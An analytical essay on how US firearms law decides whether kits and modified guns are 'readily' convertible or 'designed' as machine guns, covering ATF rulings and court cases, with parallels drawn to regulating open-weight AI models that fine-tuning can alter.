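Justice Alito agreed in his dissent that the act covers the two Polymer80 products, so he was not defending the view that only the object as it stands counts. He disputed only the majority's test for the challenge to ATF's rule, which was much the same as the test in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Under *Salerno*, a challenge to a whole statute as unconstitutional generally fails if the statute would be valid in any circumstances.

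Alito thought the main reason for the test was respect for elected legislatures, which doesn't extend to an agency's rule. Two earlier decisions had used it for agency rules, but neither explained why. He thought challengers would almost always lose under the test, because an agency would rarely write a rule that was wrong in every application. He also considered it "extremely unfair" to treat these challengers as having accepted the test, since the government had raised it in a single paragraph and nobody had asked them about it at the hearing. He would have ordered more briefing or sent the case back.

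Thomas illustrated the problem with an imaginary law that defines a motorcycle as a motor-powered, two-wheeled vehicle with pedals. Suppose an agency adds that the term includes any motorised vehicle. The addition is obviously wrong, but it would pass the majority's test because some motorised vehicles are motorcycles. Gorsuch replied that the Court would leave the matter for another day because nobody had argued for a different test, so he didn't answer the objection on its merits. The objection doesn't show that kits fall outside the act, but it explains how the majority could uphold the rule without deciding whether ATF's definition went too far.

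### Released models and deployed systems

Some writers on AI policy draw a similar line between a model and a working product that uses it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), who had helped to develop the fine-tuning of language models, criticised a California bill intended to make developers confirm that large models were safe before releasing them. He distinguished releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. In his view, harm can occur only once somebody connects the model to something it can affect. He wanted the law to cover deployed systems, including those a company uses only internally, but not the release of models.

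Howard wrote that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely alter how a model behaves. His example was Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from China that repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. A version fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time answered quite differently.

A supporter of the readiness test would take this as a reason to judge a model by what it could do after a little work. Howard drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if anyone can quickly turn a model to any purpose, no developer can show that it is safe, so a law requiring them to show this amounts to a ban on release. The firearms cases raise this problem less sharply, because most objects can't readily become guns.

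This objection works well against a law that requires proof of safety in general, but it is weaker against a rule about one hazardous skill. Fine-tuning Qwen changed how it answered questions on subjects that its training had probably already covered. That result doesn't show that a few hours' work can add any skill to any model, so a readiness test might still separate models with a suppressed skill from models that never had it.

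In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that governments have historically regulated how people use technology. He noted that no single law covers how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with one is liable. The article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome. Firearms don't fit this pattern well, because Congress requires gun makers and dealers to have licenses and also punishes people who misuse guns.

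An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes a more practical case against judging a model by its capabilities before release. Regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting in which the model might operate, including tools that did not exist when they tested it. The piece calls this "practically impossible" and recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead. Regulators would still judge the system by what it does now, but they would repeat the check as the system changes. This works better for a model that stays on a company's computers than for one that people have downloaded and altered privately.

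Judging only the system as deployed would have much the same advantage as ATF's photographs. Regulators could test the system in front of them without predicting who might modify it, and developers would know their duties on the day of release. But a trivial change could then separate a regulated thing from an unregulated one. Under Howard's proposal, a company could publish the weights of the flaw-finding model described earlier, and the law would apply only to whoever removed the refusals and put the model to use. Howard accepted that another developer could always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that regulation can only define what is legal. This may be enough when the other developer is a business that regulators can easily find. It offers much less protection against a criminal working at home, whom the authorities might identify only after the harm.

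The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that rules aimed at models or at uses would deal well with the most worrying risks of frontier AI. It recommends regulating large AI developers as companies, the way American law already regulates banks and insurers. Coverage would then not depend on what any one model could do, as released or after modification. The GCA still requires a judgment about the object, because a company needs a licence only if the things it sells are firearms.

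## The view that design decides

Supporters and opponents of ATF's kit rule disagreed about how much ease of conversion should matter. Under the National Firearms Act's design test, a gun's status depends instead on what its maker built into it. Neither the act nor ATF's regulations define "designed". ATF's *Revising Machine Gun Definition in Response to Supreme Court Decision* (2026) deleted the agency's text on bump stocks, accessories that use a rifle's recoil to speed up its fire, but left the statutory phrase unchanged. Much of the phrase's meaning in practice comes from three short rulings that ATF issued in 1982 and 1983 and from the court cases that followed.

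### Three ATF rulings

The KG-9 was a 9-millimetre pistol that fired one shot for each pull of the trigger. According to Forgotten Weapons' *Interdynamic MP-9 SMG*, the company behind it had first developed a submachine gun, found no customers and decided to sell a semiautomatic version in the United States. In Ruling 82-2, ATF classified the pistol as a machine gun, citing a combination of three features in the firing mechanism that it said sporting guns do not normally have. Another part limited the pistol to one shot per pull, and a simple alteration to that part allowed automatic fire.

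ATF relied on both the features and the alteration. A gun can resemble a submachine gun inside and still be hard to convert, and an easy alteration alone is weak evidence of how the maker designed the gun. The ruling does not state how long the alteration took or how much skill it required.

ATF couldn't apply the readiness test to the KG-9 because it read the test as covering only guns that had once fired automatically. It relied instead on a broad reading of "designed", which its handbook now repeats. That reading covers guns that have never been automatic if a simple change to existing parts would make them so. In effect, this brought the machine-gun clause close to the Gun Control Act's coverage of convertible weapons. It also made the clause's scope depend heavily on the word "simple", which is no more precise than "readily".

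ATF applied the ruling only to pistols made on or after 19 January 1982. The machine-gun definition is part of the tax code, under which an agency's rulings apply retroactively unless the agency limits them. About 2,500 KG-9s were made before the ruling, according to Forgotten Weapons. Two pistols with the same mechanism could therefore differ in legal status because one was made a few days later. The cutoff was fair to people who had bought the pistol in good faith, but it is hard to reconcile with the test, since the older pistols had the design that ATF objected to. The makers redesigned the firing mechanism and sold the result as the KG-99.

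Ruling 82-8 used the same reasoning for two more pistols and a carbine, with a cut-off date of 21 June 1982. ATF still marks the ruling as active. Ruling 83-5 dealt with the YAC STEN MK II, a semiautomatic carbine with the same design as the STEN, a British submachine gun of the Second World War, except for one modified part. ATF set no cut-off date for this ruling, so it also covered carbines that customers already owned. ATF also tightened the wording slightly, from "design features" that make automatic fire easier, which could include features found in many ordinary guns, to "specific machinegun design features".

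### How the courts received ATF's reading

The Eleventh Circuit considered ATF's wording in *S.W. Daniel, Inc. v. United States of America* (Hill, 1987). S.W. Daniel, a gun manufacturer, wanted a refund of the taxes, at $400 a gun, on 168 single-shot guns that the government had classified as machine guns. The trial judge had instructed the jury on the design test in almost the words of Ruling 82-8, and the company objected that this went further than the statute. Judge Hill approved the instruction, but relied on another clause of the statute, which covers any combination of parts from which someone can assemble a machine gun. He reasoned that if a single-shot gun contains every part of a machine gun plus one extra, removable part, its owner already has the full set.

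The jury had found that people would convert these guns only "in extreme cases" and that conversion took skill. Hill thought the likelihood of conversion irrelevant under the clause he was applying. The case is weaker support for the design test than it looks, because the trial had concentrated on other parts of the definition and Hill never interpreted "designed to shoot".

Two years earlier, the Tenth Circuit had upheld Ruling 83-5 in *York v. Secretary of Treasury* (Logan, 1985). William York, who made the STEN carbine, had ignored ATF's request for a sample, so the agency bought one commercially. It classified the gun, then told him to recall those he had sold and refund the buyers. York complained that ATF had left similar guns alone. An ATF officer replied that York had only rearranged the parts of the British original, while several of the other guns were not designed to accept machine-gun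 parts.

Logan accepted this distinction. York had a reputation for skirting regulations, but Logan found that ATF had based its ruling on the properties of the gun and not on the "alleged proclivities of its maker". He also thought the risk of error was low, because the evidence was engineering data and depended little on witnesses' honesty. That is an advantage of the design test. But Logan deferred to ATF's interpretation of "designed" unless it was plainly wrong, and York's lawyer had admitted that he could not show that the gun could not be converted.

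### The maker's purpose or the gun's features

"Designed" can refer to what a maker had in mind or to what the maker produced. In *USA v. Gravel* (2011), the Second Circuit leaned towards the first reading. Sean Gravel had stolen an M-16 rifle from a Vermont police car. Its manufacturer had built it to fire automatically, but the police had since removed a part it needed to do so. Gravel argued that the police had redesigned the rifle and that "is designed" refers to its present state. The court relied on dictionaries that define designing as planning something in the mind, and held that a gun is designed for whatever its maker conceived it to do, regardless of later changes. It added that Congress would not have needed the readiness test if "designed" already took account of such changes.

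The Second Circuit also cited ATF's three rulings and *S.W. Daniel* in support. The rulings fit Gravel's case poorly, since they define the design test as covering guns that have never worked as machine guns. Gravel's rifle had worked as one, so his was the simpler case of a machine gun with a part missing.

The Ninth Circuit judged design by objective features in *United States v. Thomas Kuzma* (Collins, 2020). Kuzma managed a gun-parts supplier in Arizona, where agents found a receiver on a workshop shelf. It could not fire, but it had the features of a machine-gun receiver and lacked the blocking bar that makers weld into semiautomatic versions to keep machine-gun parts from fitting. An ATF expert completed the gun with parts from the agency's own stock, and it fired automatically. Kuzma testified that the receiver "was never intended for anything but shop testing", and he argued that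 "designed" refers to the maker's intention.

Collins rejected that reading because the same definition covers conversion parts that are "designed and intended" for their purpose. If "designed" already included intention, "and intended" would add nothing. A test based on intention would also be unfair to later owners, who can examine a gun but cannot know what its maker was thinking. He held that a weapon is designed to shoot automatically if its structure would allow it to do so without some minor defect, just as a car with a dead battery is still designed for driving.

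Before ATF issued its rulings, the Eighth Circuit had also read the phrase narrowly, refusing in *United States v. John Keith McCauley* (1979) to extend it to devices that lack irreplaceable parts. The Ninth Circuit has kept to Collins's definition. In *United States v. Kittson* (2025), where a gun met both the design test and the readiness test, it cited his opinion, and its model jury instructions quote his wording.

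That definition may be too narrow for ATF's rulings. Collins observed that the agency's phrase about "simple alteration" could cover devices that gain an automatic capacity not already present in their design, which would arguably exceed the statute. He did not have to decide this, because Kuzma's receiver already had the necessary features. The KG-9 would be a good test. Its makers deliberately included the part that limited the pistol to one shot, and the part worked, so it was not a defect. If courts outside the Ninth Circuit followed Collins strictly, the KG-9 might fall outside the design test. Collins also gave ATF's interpretation no deference, because interpreting criminal laws is the courts' job, so the approach that helped the agency against York in 1985 would not have helped it here.

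### What the test rewards and what it misses

A maker controls a gun's design and knows what it is before selling anything. The KG-99 shows the incentive that a design test gives makers, who replaced a particular mechanism after ATF objected to it. ATF notes in its handbook that the German company Heckler & Koch built its semiautomatic guns so that they would not accept the trigger parts of its automatic ones. According to Michel & Associates' *Legal Memoranda*, ATF's Ruling 2010-3 treats one part of the Vickers/Maxim type of gun as a machine-gun receiver if, among other things, it lacks a block that ATF has approved.

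Approved blocks make the law easier to follow, but installing them can become a formality. ATF generally does not treat a receiver with a blocking bar as a machine gun, even though its own expert testified at Kuzma's trial that some machine-gun parts fit despite the bar.

The more serious weakness is that a gun may be easy to convert even though nobody designed it to be. Suppose an ordinary sporting rifle, with none of the features ATF listed, happened to fire automatically after one small change. It would be as dangerous as the KG-9, but the design test would probably not cover it. The readiness test might not cover it either, at least as ATF read that test in 1982, because the rifle would never have been automatic. The agency later read the test more broadly. *F.J. Vollmer Company, Inc. v. Higgins* (Randolph, 1994) notes that by then ATF believed "readily restored" could apply even to weapons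 that nobody had ever assembled.

That D.C. Circuit case also shows that the law can treat guns differently because of physical details, even when they are equally easy to convert. The Vollmer company had altered semiautomatic rifle receivers, removing the only two physical differences between them and machine-gun receivers. It called the changes cosmetic, and they weren't needed to install the conversion kits that it legally owned. Randolph still agreed with ATF that the altered receivers were machine guns. But he held that one receiver, which Vollmer had changed back, was no longer a machine gun. As far as he could tell, a new semiautomatic receiver was just as easy to turn into a machine-gun receiver as the restored one, and he found it "incredible" that every new one could be illegal.

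### A design test for AI models

Applied to AI by analogy, a design test would have a regulator examine what the developer built instead of measuring how long an outsider took to change it. The regulator could start with the training data. Leaving dangerous technical material out of the data resembles the approach taken with the KG-99, whose makers changed the mechanism itself. Teaching a model to refuse after it has learned the material is closer to the KG-9, which had the mechanism and one part holding it back. The flaw-finding model described earlier resembles York's carbine even more closely, because its developer deliberately built the skill and then added refusals.

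The regulator could also examine whether the developer designed the safeguards to survive fine-tuning. This matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because a safeguard that works only on unaltered weights gives little protection once anyone can download them. But a safeguard designed to be durable may not be, and testing it means trying to remove it, which again raises the question of how much work to allow. A list of approved methods would avoid that question and give developers certainty, but a method might stay on the list after people had learned to get round it, much as the blocking bar kept its legal value despite its gaps.

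Evidence would be harder to obtain for AI models than it was for guns. When York refused to send a sample, ATF could get one and inspect it. A regulator can download an open-weight model, but the weights do not include a record of what the developer removed from the training data or why. For the test to work, the law would have to require developers to keep such records and show them to the regulator, and officials would have to trust developers more than Logan had to trust York.

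The dispute between purpose and features arises again over what the developer knew. Collins's point about later owners applies well to AI models, because people who download a model can't know what its developer intended. That is a reason to classify the model by its features and consider the developer's knowledge when deciding on penalties. Collins noted that the government must in any case prove that a defendant knew of the characteristics that brought a gun within the NFA.

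Yet it is less clear what counts as a feature of a model. According to Collins, a receiver equally suited to semiautomatic and automatic guns is not a machine-gun receiver. By the same reasoning, a general ability to write code would not count as a design for attacking software, although it may be most of what an attacker needs. This approach would spare many harmless models, but it would also miss a hazardous skill that nobody planned, just as it would miss a sporting rifle that was not designed for conversion but can easily be converted.

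The developer's knowledge could fill part of that gap. If a developer found the skill in its own tests and released the model unchanged, a regulator could reasonably treat leaving the skill in as a deliberate choice. But this would favor developers who never tested, so the rule would also have to require testing.

ATF's cut-off dates would be awkward to apply to open-weight models. The exemption for early KG-9s covered a fixed number of pistols, because the makers could not produce more of them after the date. Anyone who has an open-weight model can keep copying it, so an exemption for models released before a certain day would cover every later copy. ATF also told York to recall what it had already distributed, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do.

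## The view that an open-ended test gives no fair notice

Words like "readily" and "simple" leave much for ATF and the courts to decide case by case. Some opponents of the agency's 2022 rule consider this unconstitutional, because people can't obey a law if they can't tell what it covers. On 17 August 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth agreed with them. The Supreme Court had upheld the rule in 2025, but it had considered only whether the rule exceeded the Gun Control Act, and both sides accepted that the constitutional questions were still open.

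### When a law is too vague

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Courts take this to mean that a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. But a law doesn't have to be precise. Many valid criminal laws depend on whether an act was "reasonable" or a risk "substantial", and a jury may convict someone who guessed wrong.

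Some laws have to be clearer than others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses, which can study the rules and may be able to ask officials what they mean, or when it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. Courts tolerate less when the penalties are criminal or when the law might deter people from exercising a constitutional right. These factors conflict in the case of ATF's rule. It falls mainly on companies, which can ask for a classification letter, but a breach can be a crime and the Constitution protects the right to bear arms.

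### What O'Connor decided

Crump (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, reports that only two challengers were left after the Supreme Court's decision, the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed. Columbia Gorge News describes Defense Distributed as a company that had sold partly finished rifle receivers and a kit for completing them. O'Connor at first refused to protect the two challengers while the case continued. In March 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) was still asking him for an injunction to last through its appeal of that refusal. Five months later he gave both challengers a final judgment on their constitutional claims.

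In *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, Josh C describes two main faults that O'Connor found in the rule. ATF lists eight factors for deciding whether someone can readily finish an item, but it says others may count too and sets no weights or threshold. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about a kit and still classify it differently. The rule also exempts raw material until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. O'Connor complained that a block of metal becomes regulated at "some unknown point" on its way to being a gun. Crump also objects that ATF may consider any templates, instructions or marketing that go with a part, so someone who has only the part cannot be sure of its status.

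Gorsuch had noticed much the same uncertainty in 2025 and treated it as an ordinary feature of language, since he needed only one kit and one frame that the act clearly covered. A vagueness challenge is about the products that are neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded, so the two judges could agree on which products are uncertain and still reach opposite results.

O'Connor wrote that ATF's test came down to "guesswork and intuition". The phrase comes from *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that pose a serious risk of injury. The provision required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court contrasted this with applying a loose standard to what a defendant actually did, which is usually acceptable. ATF's test is somewhere between the two. The kit is a real object,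 and an official can time somebody finishing it, but the answer also depends on the assumed skill and tools of an imagined buyer. *Johnson* therefore supports O'Connor less fully than the phrase suggests.

Another difficulty for his ruling is that a company whose product a law plainly covers generally can't complain that the law is unclear as applied to others. The Supreme Court had held that the act covers Polymer80's kit. If Defense Distributed's kit is about as easy to finish, its seller had fair notice, however unclear the rule may be for products that are harder to finish. *Johnson* loosened this principle by holding that a law can be void even though some conduct clearly falls under it. The Court did not say how many clear cases would be enough to uphold a law.

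O'Connor also ruled for the challengers under the Second Amendment. The two sides did not seem to dispute that the amendment protects making and repairing guns, so the government had to show that its rule fit a historical tradition of regulation. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor thought those laws were meant to prevent accidents and had little to do with tracing home-made guns, which he found had been common and unregulated.

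The government won the other three claims, all under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. According to Crump, O'Connor found that ATF had adequately explained its change of position by pointing to new technology and crime data. Engelhardt had called the same change arbitrary three years earlier. CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026) suggests that these losses will matter little to the challengers, since a new rule can fix a procedural fault but not a constitutional one. That is true of the Second Amendment ground, but an agency can fix vagueness by writing a clearer rule.

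### Who the ruling protects

The injunction protects Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. It covers only Defense Distributed's M1911 frames and its G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. Everyone else must still follow the rule, as The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* (2026) notes. For now, the legal status of one of these receivers can depend on whether its owner has joined the foundation. NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver”* (2026), an article by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, nonetheless presents the decision as a roadmap for further challenges.

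The Justice Department had defended the rule in court even though a previous administration wrote it. A lawyer at Everytown, a gun-control group, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and urged an appeal, while Gun Owners of America urged the department not to appeal. On 23 August, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported that the administration was still deciding whether to appeal. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, so the deadline would have fallen in mid-October. Public reporting does not make clear whether the government appealed in time or sought a stay. In the separate case about registering untaxed NFA weapons, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) cites sources who said the president had told the department not to appeal.

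The agency may change the rule itself. In its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May 2026, ATF said it was still reviewing its more technically difficult rules and would publish a proposal on frames and receivers if the review called for one. On the other side of the dispute, California and the gun-control group Giffords sued over a Biden-era ghost gun rule, but a federal appeals court threw out their lawsuit four days after O'Connor's ruling (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*).

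### What happened when ATF tried to be more exact

ATF had already had a similar dispute over stabilising braces, which attach to the back of a heavy pistol. The maker of the first one described it as an aid for people with limited strength. A brace can also let someone fire the pistol from the shoulder, and a gun designed and intended for that is a rifle. The NFA applies to rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches.

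In 2021 ATF proposed a worksheet that gave points for a gun's features. Its *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 237,000 comments, many of which called the worksheet confusing and needlessly complex. The final rule of January 2023 replaced the worksheet with a test of whether the brace offered enough surface to rest against a shoulder, followed by six further factors, including the gun's weight and the maker's advertising.

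The Eighth Circuit objected that ATF had not said how much surface area was enough or explained how it would judge the advertising. It accepted that an agency may weigh many factors together if it defines and explains them. In June 2024, O'Connor went further in *Mock v. Garland*, finding all six factors "impermissibly vague" and striking down the whole rule. He also wrote the 2026 Texas ruling, so the Eighth Circuit's narrower criticism is better independent support for that ruling than *Mock* is.

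In May 2026, ATF proposed to delete the factors and rely on the words of the statute "without further elaboration". It admitted that the factors had confused the people they were meant to help. But makers would learn nothing new from the deletion. They would still have the doubts that the factors failed to remove, and the agency would resolve those doubts by classifying guns one at a time.

The same could happen with "readily". If higher courts agreed with O'Connor about ATF's definition, the word would remain in the GCA and still apply to kits, but without a list of factors. The eight unweighted factors may not make the word clear, but removing them would probably not make it clearer. This lends some support to Knighton's (2026) view in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'* that the ruling could affect other firearms laws that use such terms. The NFA's clause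 on machine guns would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

### The older decisions

ATF answers that courts have already rejected this complaint. It gave O'Connor a list of decisions going back to *United States v. Campbell*, a Fifth Circuit case from 1970. Defense Distributed (2025) replied in a July brief that ATF had conceded that *Campbell* did not consider the question now in dispute. The company noted that other decisions on the list came from courts whose rulings do not bind a judge in Texas. It also quoted Judge Oldham, who had called ATF's authorities a "mishmash" of cases under two different statutes.

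The list is better evidence about the statutes than about ATF's rule. If judges have applied "readily" to particular guns for half a century, the word can't be meaningless, and a general challenge to it should probably fail. But the GCA does not apply a readiness test to frames. ATF's rule added that test in 2022, together with the phrase "clearly identifiable", so older cases about whole guns are weak evidence of how clear those additions are.

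Defense Distributed had more difficulty challenging the second phrase. ATF argued that the company lacked standing because it had not shown that the phrase affected its own products. The company answered that its parts fell squarely within the provision. It had to say this to establish standing, but the answer is somewhat at odds with the claim that nobody can tell what the provision covers.

### Wilful and knowing breaches

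Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in 2025 but wrote a concurrence about sellers who do not realise that a kit is legally a firearm. He pointed out that the GCA generally punishes dealing without a licence, failing to keep records or omitting a serial number only when the person acted "willfully". In criminal law, this usually requires the government to prove that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. The provision on background checks uses "knowingly", which usually requires knowledge of the facts but not of the law.

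Under the first standard, a company that honestly believes the act does not cover its borderline kit commits no crime by selling it without a licence. The vague line then matters much less, because sellers who are misled by it have a defence. But the standard does not protect everyone who is ignorant of the details. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government need not prove that a man who resold pistols in Brooklyn knew of the licensing requirement, as long as he knew he was breaking the law.

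"Knowingly" protects a seller less than "willfully" does. A seller may know that an average customer takes three hours to finish a kit but not know whether three hours counts as "readily". If knowing the time is enough, the seller can be guilty of skipping a background check after an honest mistake about the law. If the seller must also know that the kit is readily convertible, "knowingly" protects almost as much as "willfully", since few people can know the answer to a question on which judges disagree.

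Neither standard helps a company that wants to comply but can't work out how. It may stop selling a lawful product, or pay for licences and records it doesn't need. The defence also becomes stronger the less a seller finds out, so Sotomayor's warning to companies that choose not to ask ATF is important.

### Asking the agency first

Sotomayor answered the complaint about fair notice by saying that a maker in doubt can ask for a classification letter. The Court's decision in *Hoffman Estates* supports her, since the Court counted the chance to consult an agency in a law's favour. The challengers replied that the letters are neither public nor binding.

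When ATF keeps its letters secret, one maker cannot learn from another's, and outsiders can't easily check whether ATF treats similar products alike. William York made that complaint about his STEN carbine in the 1980s. The Internal Revenue Service handles a similar problem by publishing its rulings for individual taxpayers with the names removed, although other taxpayers may not cite them as precedent. ATF could publish its letters the same way, leaving out trade secrets.

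The brace dispute shows what can happen when letters don't bind. A licensed company submitted the first brace in November 2012, and ATF concluded that adding it to a pistol would not make the pistol a rifle. In its 2023 rule, ATF told many owners of braced pistols to register, refit, hand in or destroy them. ATF's rule on frames likewise withdrew letters that had cleared partly complete frames and required makers to resubmit the frames. A letter still helps, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that someone who relied on ATF's written approval broke the law wilfully, but it is much less useful as a basis for investing in a factory.

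A letter also covers only the sample. ATF had approved Goodwin Lee's three handmade starter guns, but the factory versions turned out to be easier to convert. If the approval had bound ATF for every later product of the same name, the factory guns would have been allowed too, so a fair rule would bind the agency only for products that match the sample.

### Three remedies applied to AI

A law covering any AI model that someone could "readily" make dangerous would invite the same complaint. The firearms disputes suggest three ways to address it. A legislature could replace "readily" with a numerical threshold, have an agency decide in advance which models are covered, or punish only developers who knew they were breaking the law.

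The NFA's 16-inch limit for rifle barrels shows how well a numerical limit can work. Anyone can check it with a tape measure, and it has lasted because barrel length is closely related to how easily someone could hide the gun, which was Congress's concern. AI laws have mostly based their thresholds on the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26.

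Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), on the grounds that training computation correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and warned against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A limit used this way gives developers clear notice of whether they must submit to testing, but doesn't settle what happens after the tests.

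A fixed limit on training computation becomes outdated mainly because training methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given skill each year, a model that required 10^26 operations when a law passed would need about a sixteenth of that four years later, well below the limit. Methods have improved faster than that. Such a limit also suits latent capability poorly, because it measures the computation used in training, not how much further work would bring out a hazardous skill.

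A legislature could instead set a numerical limit for that further work, for example by covering any model that an outsider could make dangerous for less than $1,000. As computing became cheaper, this limit would cover more models, including some that were lawful at release and that no one had altered. The legislature could avoid this by using the cost on the day of release, but the test would then leave out the conditions in which people later use the model.

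**Advance rulings.** An agency could test a model before release and tell the developer whether the law covers it. This handles borderline cases better than a number does, because the testers can weigh cost against skill for each model. The difficulty with samples would be worse than for guns, since companies update their models often and someone may find a cheaper way to bring out a skill soon after the ruling. A ruling could bind the agency for a fixed period and for one version of the model. Publishing it would give other developers notice, but a full account of how testers drew out a dangerous skill might help people misuse it, so the agency would have to publish the result and the cost of the work but withhold the method.

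**Limiting penalties to knowing breaches** would protect developers who make an honest mistake. It would work well with advance rulings, because a developer who released a model after an adverse ruling could hardly claim ignorance. But it works only through punishment. A gun company that misjudges a kit can stop selling it when ATF objects, in time to avoid most of the harm. If a developer honestly misjudges an open-weight model, no one can punish the developer or withdraw the copies.

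## How much work counts as "readily"

Anyone who applies a readiness test has to decide how much work is too much. Congress gave no figure, and the Supreme Court didn't need to set one in 2025 because it could decide the case on a single kit that was plainly easy to finish. Lower courts have faced the question since the early 1970s, mostly in National Firearms Act cases about old military guns that had been welded shut, cut in half or stripped of parts. In one case the judges accepted a full working day of work as "readily", while in another a gun that needed only three minutes of work did not count as a machine gun.

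### The decided cases

The working-day figure comes from *United States v. Smith* (1973), in which the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing a welded Thompson submachine gun. In *United States v. Woodlan*, by contrast, there was evidence that two minutes' work could make the defendant's rifle fire automatically. In 1990, the Seventh Circuit affirmed the conviction of Ralph Ross, whose 1915 French machine gun had a plug of weld in its chamber. An ATF agent thought that someone could restore the gun within several hours.

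In *United States v. Catanzaro* (1973), a federal district court in Connecticut refused to dismiss charges over a shotgun that had broken and missing parts and a barrel shorter than the NFA's 18-inch minimum. ATF had rebuilt the gun in about an hour. In *United States v. Dodson* (2013), the Sixth Circuit considered a Second World War submachine gun that the government had sawn in half and disposed of as scrap. ATF welded the halves back together, added spare parts and had the gun working after 90 minutes of labour.

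ATF's clearest defeat came after it seized seven exhibits from the National Rifle Association's museum in Washington. In *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), Judge Gasch of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered their return. In 2006, two appeals courts considered the same model of rebuilt M-14 rifle, the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. One TRW, Model M14 et al* and the Ninth Circuit in a ruling on Mark Brown's rifle.

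| Object | Court | Time | Tools | Skill | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catanzaro's shotgun | U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 1973 | About 1 hour | Not stated | ATF firearms officer | Under $15 for parts | Covered |
| Dodson's submachine gun | Sixth Circuit, 2013 | 90 minutes | Widely available equipment, common welding | ATF staff | Not stated | Covered |
| Brown's rebuilt M-14 | Ninth Circuit, 2006 | 45 minutes (ATF); about 2 hours (owner's expert) | Common tools, simple welding | Skilled worker | Not stated | Covered |
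| Alverson's rebuilt M-14 | Sixth Circuit, 2006 | 45 minutes (ATF); up to 6 hours (owner's expert) | Common tools (ATF); machines for making parts (owner's expert) | Gunsmith | Not stated | Covered |
| Smith's submachine gun | Eighth Circuit, 1973 | About 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Not stated | Not stated | Covered |
| Museum's Colt AR-15 prototype | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1980 | 3 minutes, with parts from a working gun | Not stated | ATF expert | Not stated | Not covered |
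| Museum's T-44-E4 rifle | Same | Over 4 hours | Fully equipped gun shop | Master gunsmith | Over $65,000 of equipment | Not covered |
| Museum's T-48 rifle | Same | Under 4 hours (ATF); at least 30 hours (museum's expert) | Fully equipped gun shop | Expert gunsmith | About $65,000 of equipment | Not covered |
| Museum's two Gyrojet rocket pistols | Same | 12 hours and 13¾ hours | Gun shop | Master gunsmith | $65,000 of equipment | Not covered |

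The $65,000 is the value of a whole workshop in 1980. Gasch did not say how much it would cost to hire a gunsmith who already had a workshop. The machine shop in Smith's case may have held equipment worth as much, but nobody estimated its value.

### Two rulings on the same rifle

A dealer called MK Specialties had built both rifles from cut-up M-14 machine guns. Brown owned one in Arizona, and ATF seized the other in January 2002 from William Alverson, an expert gunsmith. The same ATF officer, Richard Vasquez, wrote the agency's report in both cases, and the same lawyer argued both appeals.

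Vasquez estimated that someone could make Alverson's rifle fire automatically in about 45 minutes with common tools. In Brown's case, ATF had evidence from an actual conversion of an identical rifle, which took 45 minutes. In each of two tests, the converted rifle fired three shots with one pull of the trigger.

Brown's expert was Michael Kelly Sr., the owner of MK Specialties. He agreed that ATF's process would work but said it left out a step and would take about two hours in all. Alverson's expert, Robert Kraft, estimated two to three hours with hand-made parts, or four to six hours to meet the original manufacturer's specifications. Kelly later estimated about five hours to meet the military's specifications. The two experts roughly agreed, and their estimates varied with how good the finished gun had to be.

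Both cases had ended without a trial, so the appeals judges had to accept the owner's version of any genuinely disputed fact. For the Sixth Circuit, Judge Karen Nelson Moore assumed six hours of work, because Kraft had warned that hand-made parts might make the rifle malfunction. Judge McKeown of the Ninth Circuit assumed two hours. She thought military specifications were irrelevant, since the statute requires only that the gun can be made to fire automatically. She also held that Brown could not create a dispute by having his expert contradict himself.

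McKeown's choice seems closer to the statute's text, because a gun that fires two rounds at one pull of the trigger meets the definition even if it jams soon afterwards. Moore's choice favored Alverson, but he lost anyway, so her ruling became authority that "readily" covers a much longer job than the evidence required.

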